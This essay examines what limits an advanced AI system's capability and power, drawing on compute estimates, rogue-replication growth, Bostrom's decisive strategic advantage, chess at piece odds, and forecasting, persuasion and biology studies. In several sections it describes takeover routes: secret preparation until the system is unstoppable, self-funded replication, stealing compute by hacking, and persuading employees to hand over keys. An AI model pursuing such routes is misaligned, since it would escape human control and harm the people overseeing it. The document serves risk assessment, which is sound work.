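AI Impacts points out that the statistics of a chaotic system's motion are often predictable even when nobody can say exactly what the system will do. A casino can make money without predicting any single spin of the roulette wheel. Similarly, a swindler who writes to a million people needs to know roughly how many will reply, not which ones. An assessor who is reassured by the unpredictability of individual people would have to show that the harm in question depends on predicting individuals.

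### What computational hardness rules out

Some problems are hard even with perfect information, because finding the answer takes too long. The usual example is a lorry driver who wants the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 60 towns there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, more than 10⁴¹ times the number of bit erasures that the data centres' 2025 electricity could have powered at Landauer's limit. No computer will ever find the shortest route by checking every one.

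Computer scientists classify this problem as NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. One example is whether a round trip shorter than 1,000 km exists, since anyone given such a route can add up the distances. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method of solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

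If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, even a superintelligence has no method that quickly finds the best answer to every instance of an NP-hard problem, however large. But it may not need one, because this limit concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier. Programs have found the provably shortest route through tens of thousands of points by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. A slightly longer route is also usually good enough, and when the distances obey the ordinary rules of geometry, a quick method always finds one at most 50% longer than the shortest. Complexity theory does not rule out a haulage firm routinely finding routes within 1% of the best possible, which would be enough to beat its competitors.

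An assessor can therefore learn very little from NP-hardness about what a system could gain. Undecidability, the existence of questions that no program can answer correctly in every case, causes more trouble for people trying to verify a system than for the system itself. In some narrower cases, the energy needed for computation does set a useful limit. Suppose a developer encrypts a file with a random 256-bit key, and an intruder has no better method than trying keys. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If each attempt erases one bit, trying them all at room temperature would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years at its present output.

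Engineers rely on limits like that when they design systems, but this one applies only to reaching the file by guessing the key. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcuts. Even a proof that breaking them is NP-hard would not be enough, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and a cipher has to be hard to break with almost every key. In a domain with many possible actions, there are also ways to succeed without breaking the cipher. The intruder may find the key on another computer or persuade an employee to hand it over.

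### How many copies the hardware could run

Existing computers set a tighter limit. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone with enough chips can run many copies at once. Training usually takes far more computing power than running a copy, so the hardware that trained a model can run many copies of it.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky made an estimate on this basis in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined that around 2036 someone would build an AI able to do almost any intellectual work that a person can do remotely by computer. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. With as much computation as the training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computation could run some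 300 million copies for a year, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky used the estimate to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone, even if they were no cleverer than people. Whether numbers or ability turn into influence so readily is a separate dispute. The arithmetic is sound, but both inputs are uncertain. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and with the central figure the number of copies falls to about 30 million. His figure for training was also about ten times the computing power that would be available for a training run in 2036 under the report's central estimate.

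The same division with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations gives 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 copies for a year. Counting all the chips a developer can use gives a much higher number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five leading developers, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. OpenAI's total is about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, enough for 34 million copies at Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy, or 3.4 million at the central estimate he started from.

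The figure of 34 million does not mean that OpenAI had that many remote workers available. Karnofsky estimated what an imagined system would need to run, and nobody knows what a model able to do all of a person's intellectual work would need. Chips also rarely reach their rated speed in practice. OpenAI had other uses for the hardware too, and Epoch AI says it was split roughly equally between research and serving customers in 2025.

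Estimating the number of digital workers from the text that models process avoids having to guess what a human-level system needs. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number that a person processes in a working day by reading, thinking and writing. The article explains a figure of about 7 million digital workers, but its abstract gives tens of millions. Both figures cover only tasks that the models could already do, which the abstract describes as a narrow set. If seven million digital workers could each do only a tenth of a job, they could not replace 700,000 full employees, because they would all be unable to do much the same nine-tenths.

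Other estimates of the possible size of an AI workforce range widely. *Counting AGIs* collects earlier ones, including researcher Tom Davidson's suggestion of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matches people generally. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid progress, projects that by the end of that year a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. That would be equivalent to 50 million people if speed could fully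 substitute for numbers, but it can't when copies have to wait for physical processes, such as a laboratory test that takes a week.

All these estimates describe what the owner of the hardware could do. An AI system acting on its own would first need access to the chips, and at most it could gain access to the world's whole stock. *Largest AI Data Center*, which appears to repost figures from Epoch AI, puts the total sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about three times what the five developers were using. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run 400 million copies.

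This is the most informative limit so far because it is a definite number based on counts of chips that companies have sold. But it leaves out ordinary computers, and factories make more chips every month. It also assumes that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. If better software allowed a copy to run on a tenth of that, the limit would rise to 4 billion copies with no new chips.

### How growth assumptions decide the answer

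Any estimate of what a system could acquire over years has to include a growth rate, and small differences in that rate soon outweigh everything else. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every two months grows 4,096-fold.

Karnofsky supposed that copies of an AI system doing valuable work would earn money and rent more hardware, and in 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a similar scenario called "rogue replication". If each copy spends everything it earns in one month on running copies in the next, and earns $1.12 for every dollar it costs to run, the population doubles about every six months. The population doubles about every two months if each copy earns $1.41, and shrinks if it earns 95 cents. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether the monthly profit was nearer 12% or 41% to tell whether the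 population would grow 16-fold or 4,096-fold in two years. The profit would also change as the population grew, because a large number of copies selling the same work would push down its price.

The recorded growth rates are closer together, but they still differ depending on what the forecaster measures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million, doubling about every six months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity measured in raw operations grew only 2.6-fold. The table extends each rate over two years.

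| Quantity | Rate of growth | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres, projected by the IEA for 2025–2030 | doubles in about 5 years | 1.3-fold |
| Computing capacity of AI chips, from Epoch AI | 2.6-fold a year | 7-fold |
| Largest data centre, from *Largest AI Data Center* | doubles every 7 months | 11-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power, from Epoch AI | doubles about every 6 months | 17-fold |
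| Capacity to run agents, from Epoch AI | 4.6-fold a year | 21-fold |
| Computation used to train leading language models, from Epoch AI | 5-fold a year | 25-fold |
| An assumed doubling every 2 months | 64-fold a year | 4,096-fold |

Existing resources can rule out some of these growth rates for some starting points. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every two months from the end of 2025, it would reach 7 billion H100-equivalents after two years, about 350 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at the same efficiency the new total would need nearly 7,800 gigawatts. That is about twice the world's average electricity demand in 2030, which would be about 3,600 gigawatts based on the IEA's projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours that year, around 3% of the world's electricity.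 Even much slower growth may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

The same check does not rule out rapid growth from a small start. A system that started with 100 H100-equivalents and doubled them every two months would have about 410,000 after two years, or 2% of the stock sold through 2025. Whether it could obtain them depends on prices, who notices and what they do about it, and a count of existing chips gives no information about these factors.

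Physics does not forbid very fast growth in machinery either. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double within weeks. This is one of very few public attempts to estimate how long advanced AI would take to build a particular technology, and the article calls for more. The method is to define the technology, assume a number of AI workers and their abilities, and estimate the time and materials they would need. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could do the job in three years, a billion more capable ones surely could too.

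This reasoning gives a minimum rather than an upper limit, as an incomplete list of options does, because cleverer AIs might succeed where the expert-level ones would fail. In one of the article's examples, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets in 1903 and calculated that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while solid fuels such as gunpowder could not. He was right about liquid fuels and gunpowder, but later chemists made better solid fuels, and in 1961 a rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. The equation still held, but the limit on solid fuels had depended on which fuels were known at the time.

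A developer can set a limit tight enough to use in design by confining a system to a fixed number of chips. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs allows about 20,000 copies, and the report's central estimate allows 2,000. Software improvements raise both numbers, and neither applies if the system gains access to other computers. Landauer's limit doesn't depend on assumptions about software or confinement, but at room temperature it would allow millions of times as much computation for the electricity those chips use.

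## Whether greater capability brings greater power

Researchers disagree about how readily capability turns into power, and the answer affects how much an assessor can infer from tests, which mostly measure capability. An assessor who knows how many copies of a system the world's chips could run still doesn't know how much influence those copies would gain. A million copies, each as good as the best human barrister, would win no cases if every court refused to hear them, though they might find a way to get what they wanted without going to court.

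### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that capability brings power in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He also listed six abilities that would matter most to a system seeking such a lead: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and producing economic value.

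Bostrom thought that a system would not need all six capabilities at the start, because it could use some of them to obtain the others. A system that was very good at hacking could steal computing power and use it to improve itself. A very persuasive one could get people to give it money or access to a laboratory. In his main scenario, a system improves itself until it has the full set, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

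Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what rivals have. If ten developers each own a system that can break into any computer, none has a decisive advantage over the other nine. Bostrom therefore emphasized the speed of progress. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took decades, rivals would have time to catch up, but if it took days, a project a few months ahead could finish before anyone else began.

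Kaj Sotala, who also studies long-term risks from AI, later proposed a lower threshold. He defines a system as having a "major strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which may require much less than dominating it. So even if an assessor shows that a system could not take over the world, it may still be unsafe to release.

### Power from tools, institutions and permissions

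In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. They find "superintelligent" AI, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They argue that power is what matters for AI's impact, define it as "the ability to modify one's environment", and say that people get most of it from technology. A surgeon, for example, has much the same brain as an ancestor of 20,000 years ago but can do more with anaesthetics, a hospital and a licence to operate.

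If they are right, an AI system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so an assessor has to examine its access separately from its capability. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving itself. For example, a system that rewrote its own code might design new drugs faster, but a two-year trial of each drug would take just as long.

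In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a related complaint about forecasts in which AI simply dissolves human institutions. They compare this AI to the universal solvent that alchemists hoped to find.

A reply called *AI is not normal technology* argues that intelligence has always gone together with the power to change one's surroundings. It concedes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the world's most powerful people are not its cleverest, but answers that powerful people hire clever ones, so intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. Another reply, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions the word "normal". When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced that too.

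The first reply also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor compare humans with machines. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting *with the help of AI*. The reply points out that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also makes its users more capable. It cites "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Garry Kasparov promoted these teams after losing to Deep Blue, and argued until at least 2017 that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human partner had stopped being useful by about 2013.

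The history of centaur chess is good evidence that a human partner can become useless for choosing moves. But a company director who adds nothing to the quality of an AI's decisions may still be the only person who can sign the contracts, and can refuse to. The two sides mostly agree that a system needs access to have power, but they disagree about whether a capable system could get access that nobody meant to give it. Hacking and social manipulation are on Bostrom's list because they are ways to get such access, so it matters whether AI can be more persuasive than people.

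### Headroom

Bostrom's argument also requires "headroom", the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, since people can already play it perfectly. A computer can add up a restaurant bill faster than a waiter, but its total can't be more accurate than that of a waiter who adds correctly.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala examined how far AI could surpass human intelligence. He drew on research that attributes much of human experts' skill to recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. A machine could learn patterns from far more examples than a person meets in a career, and could simulate more possibilities before acting. He accepted that prediction has real limits, but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

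Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the most accurate people in the field. They could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Since all of these people had human brains, the fivefold difference suggests that most of them were well short of the limit on how far ahead events can be predicted, but it doesn't show how close the superforecasters were to that limit.

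Sotala's argument is about AI in general, but the room to improve on human performance may be large in one task and tiny in another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes several reasons why human performance is limited. In chess, people cannot calculate enough, and a machine can do the calculating for them. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research, people lack knowledge that somebody has to collect. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess in what limits human performance.

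Some events are hard to predict by design, so greater forecasting skill helps little. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a predictable result. A perfect forecaster of football matches might do only slightly better than a good one. The same forecaster could still do much better than people at predicting, say, which companies will go bankrupt.

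### Chess with missing pieces

Chess lets us measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without a knight, a rook or a queen ("material odds"). The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have trained versions of it to play at these odds and let people play against them online.

Their most careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the program started without a rook. Its opponents each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try. The program moved at blitz speed, ran mostly on one home computer, and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

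Chess ratings let us express this as a level of skill. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The program scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so without a rook it performed like a player rated 2321. This is well above most club players and below most international masters, who hold the title one rank below grandmaster. The organisers suspected that many of the opponents, who were mostly between 12 and 23 years old, were stronger than their ratings. If so, 2321 is too low.

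The table compares these games with blitz results from the same post and with two other matches, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the last row, the program started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

| Program's handicap | Human opponents | Time for each player | Program's score |
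|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 18 games | 15 min + 10 s a move | 83% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714, 59 games | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166, 31 games | 90 min + 30 s a move | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | International masters and a grandmaster, about 300 games | about 3 min | over 86% |

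In blitz, the program without its rook beat some of the best players in the world and performed like a player rated about 2909. Over a game of 40 moves, the blitz players had about six and a half seconds for each move, while the Jerusalem players had nearly three minutes. With the same handicap, the program was almost 600 points weaker when its opponents had more time, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to score about 97%. People's own play usually differs by an estimated 500 points or so between the two speeds, according to Leela Chess Zero, so the missing rook seems to make time matter even more.

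At the slower speed, the project estimates that a rook handicap makes for a fair match against a player rated about 2400, and a knight handicap against one rated about 2600. Halving the players' time to 45 minutes raises each rating by about 100 points. The size of the handicap that superhuman skill can overcome therefore depends on who the opponent is and how long they have to think.

The figures are less reliable than they look. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of online results, comes with a warning that its statistics probably favour the program, and one user who had played over a thousand games distorted the result for a whole rating band. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports a month of games at knight odds in which the program scored 92% in both bullet (the fastest form) and blitz, and 93% in the slower rapid games. The time limit seems to have made no difference in those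 games, but the players chose it themselves, only 61 of the games were rapid, and most opponents were probably too weak for an extra knight to save them at any speed.

The estimates have also changed. An earlier post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, estimated the program's strength without a queen at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale for rapid games. By December 2025 the project reported that a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against the program with the same handicap. The faster games explain part of the difference, but the developers had also improved the program. The first figure was therefore not an upper limit on what skill could overcome, because it applied to only one version of one program.

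The program can overcome a missing rook only against unaided humans, because they make mistakes. With correct play, an extra rook is enough to win, however skilled the opponent. In Jerusalem, nobody beat the program at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, measured by comparing each move with a strong engine's choice, and some players lost with 92%. Sadler explains that at odds, keeping the position tense matters much more than finding the best moves, even if that means giving up another pawn or two. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* says that the program picks the trickiest move over the strongest, and would probably do much worse against other engines.

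### Where the chess analogy fails

A program without its queen still has 15 of its 16 pieces, and it moves as often as its opponent. An AI system in a well-made sandbox may have nothing comparable. With only a king, no chess program can checkmate its opponent, however well it plays. The results from Jerusalem suggest that we shouldn't feel safe just because a system has *somewhat* fewer resources than its opponents, but they are weak evidence about a system that has almost none.

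People guarding an AI system also have options that a chess player lacks. They can call in colleagues, take a week over a decision, use another AI system to check what the first one is doing, or switch the system off. A Jerusalem player who could consult an ordinary chess engine would almost certainly have won.

The program also had a lot of relevant practice. Its developers trained a special network for games with missing pieces, and by December 2025 its versions had played over a million games online. A system trying to take control of a company could not first practise on a million identical companies. It might rehearse parts of the plan, such as writing persuasive emails, but it would have much less chance to find out how the parts worked together.

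But the rules of chess also protect the human player, whereas a system acting in the world may have options its opponents never considered. The chess analogy may therefore overstate or understate how much an AI could achieve, depending on how much access the system has at the start and how much its opponents know about what it can do with that access.

### A predicted ceiling on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit in some important tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't do much better than trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as election results, above all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

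In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth.

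Even before the Cup, *AI is not normal technology* claimed that both predictions were becoming false. On forecasting, the Cup is stronger evidence than many earlier claims because the entrants had to predict events that had not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that most claims that AI matched the best humans had relied on questions whose answers were already known.

Still, the Cup was not the test that the prediction describes, because its questions covered a wide variety of events and the AI did not face an organised team of trained people with their own tools. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the July finding of parity on similar grounds. The superforecasters in that comparison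 had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the outcome.

The prediction has therefore not failed as written, though it looks much weaker than it did in early 2025. It would have been unwise to take it as a firm limit on AI's strategic ability. It is also unclear how much the contests reveal about planning. An agent seeking power needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action, such as whether a rival would lower its prices in response. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were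 still behind the top superforecasters.

### From good forecasts to money

Forecasting is one of the few capabilities with some record of people turning it into resources. A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. His money doubled about every two weeks, and if it kept growing at that rate for another seven months, he would have about $107 billion.

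This is unlikely to happen, because each winning bet needs someone on the other side who is wrong. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes the blog's account of a successful Kalshi trader, who said that there was only so much easy money there and his AI had already taken it. Other people were also using similar AIs. A second company, FutureSearch, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, which is respectable but will not buy it much influence. The Preseen developer's return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical AI trader could expect.

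Better forecasts can bring influence in other ways. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes hedge funds buying such forecasts and a company, Mantic, that has worked for the British government. These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves. In each case, the customer decides how to use the forecast and so gains most of the resulting power.

### A predicted ceiling on persuasion

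Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses, but the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

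In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected money for the same charity for seven years.

These results show that the best human persuaders are not close to the limit, at least in text. They do not quite test the second prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interests, and many people who give 20 pence to a children's charity are glad they did. A direct test would require researchers to try to talk people into harming themselves, such as by handing over their savings, and an ethics committee would rightly object. The earlier evidence in *AI is not normal technology* has a similar gap. It includes a study in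 which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, won most one-to-one debates, but losing a debate isn't acting against one's own interests either.

The AI's advantage also depended on the length and speed of its replies, which an operator could change. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A limit on message length would remove the AI's lead over experts, but the AI would still persuade as well as a champion debater and could talk to thousands of people at once.

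When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that needs lasting support would have to reach people repeatedly. But fading would be little protection against someone who wants a password, because they need to persuade one employee for only a few minutes. The study's participants had also agreed to talk with a stranger for about 14 minutes. Outside a paid study, a system first has to reach the people it wants to persuade and get them to reply.

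### When expert knowledge does not reach the laboratory bench

A biology trial is the clearest example of high test scores leading to little practical success. Language models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, raising fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

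Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed particular DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video, unlike text, can show how to hold a pipette.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with the models also got further through the steps of most tasks, which would matter to someone who had more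 than eight weeks.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. It cannot set an upper limit on how much those would help, or on what a trained biologist could do with them. It does show that an assessor in the summer of 2025 who had inferred a novice's chances in the laboratory from the models' test scores would probably have overestimated those chances. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, AI beat professionals at their own work. One difference is that a persuader only had to write text, whereas the novices still had to do the laboratory work by hand.

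## Predicting capabilities before a model is trained

An assessor can test a finished model, even if the scores are a poor guide to its power. A developer planning a new model has no scores, but still has to decide how much to spend on it and how securely to house it. Developers would therefore like to use the size of a planned training run to predict what the model will be able to do. They can forecast quite accurately how well the model will predict text, but inferring its capabilities from this is much harder.

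### Log-perplexity and scaling laws

At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its log-perplexity, researchers take a text that was not in the training data, look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ)/*t*

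Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or just "loss". Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, which is 2.15 here. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

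A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the results: *e* = 1.69, *a* = 406.4, *b* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The constant *e*, which is unrelated to the base of natural logarithms, is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because some text is unpredictable, such as the number that follows "The winning ticket number was".

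DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The two training runs used roughly the same amount of computation, so the formula implied that DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little data, and Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model.

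OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a similar forecast. Shortly after the training run began, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Few forecasts about AI are as good, but this one concerned the average probability that GPT-4 would give to the next token, and the small models had used the same training method.

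### OpenAI's published values

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal log-perplexity figures in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models. The figures are for base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training.

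The table lists Pachocki's figures with the capabilities he associates with them. The middle column converts each figure into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Making good use of written-out reasoning |
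| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Someone who had learned in 2022 that OpenAI would reach 0.76 would have known that a future model would typically give the correct token a probability of 47% instead of 37%. They would have found it very hard to infer that the model would solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which values. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, but the results still surprised him and his colleagues when they upgraded to the model at 0.76.

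He expects more "transformative capabilities" between log-perplexities of 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 is as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss, which makes the number easier to picture but doesn't help us predict what the model could do.

The loss itself may also become harder to forecast. Pachocki thinks AI could make a rush of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it recently has in mathematics. A scaling law fitted to today's methods predicts how adding parameters and text will lower the loss with those methods. If a better method halved the text a model needed, *b* or β would change, and the old formula would predict too high a loss.

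Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, but he does not propose a value for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

### What log-perplexity leaves out

Log-perplexity measures only pre-training. Post-training can teach a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which greatly increases what it can do without improving its log-perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, and OpenAI's figures suggest it is large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In his view, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

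According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who relied on either pre-training loss or total computation would therefore have underestimated how much OpenAI's models improved over the same period.

Mowshowitz also questions how much of the progress in mathematics the lower loss explains. Both improved over the same months, as did OpenAI's post-training and much else, so it is hard to say how strongly they are connected. This matters for the forecast at 0.68 to 0.70. Another fall in loss should bring further surprises if the mathematics results came mostly from pre-training, but if they came mostly from post-training, surprises could arrive without any fall in loss, and a developer watching only the loss would get no warning.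 The news site PYMNTS reports a related caution from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

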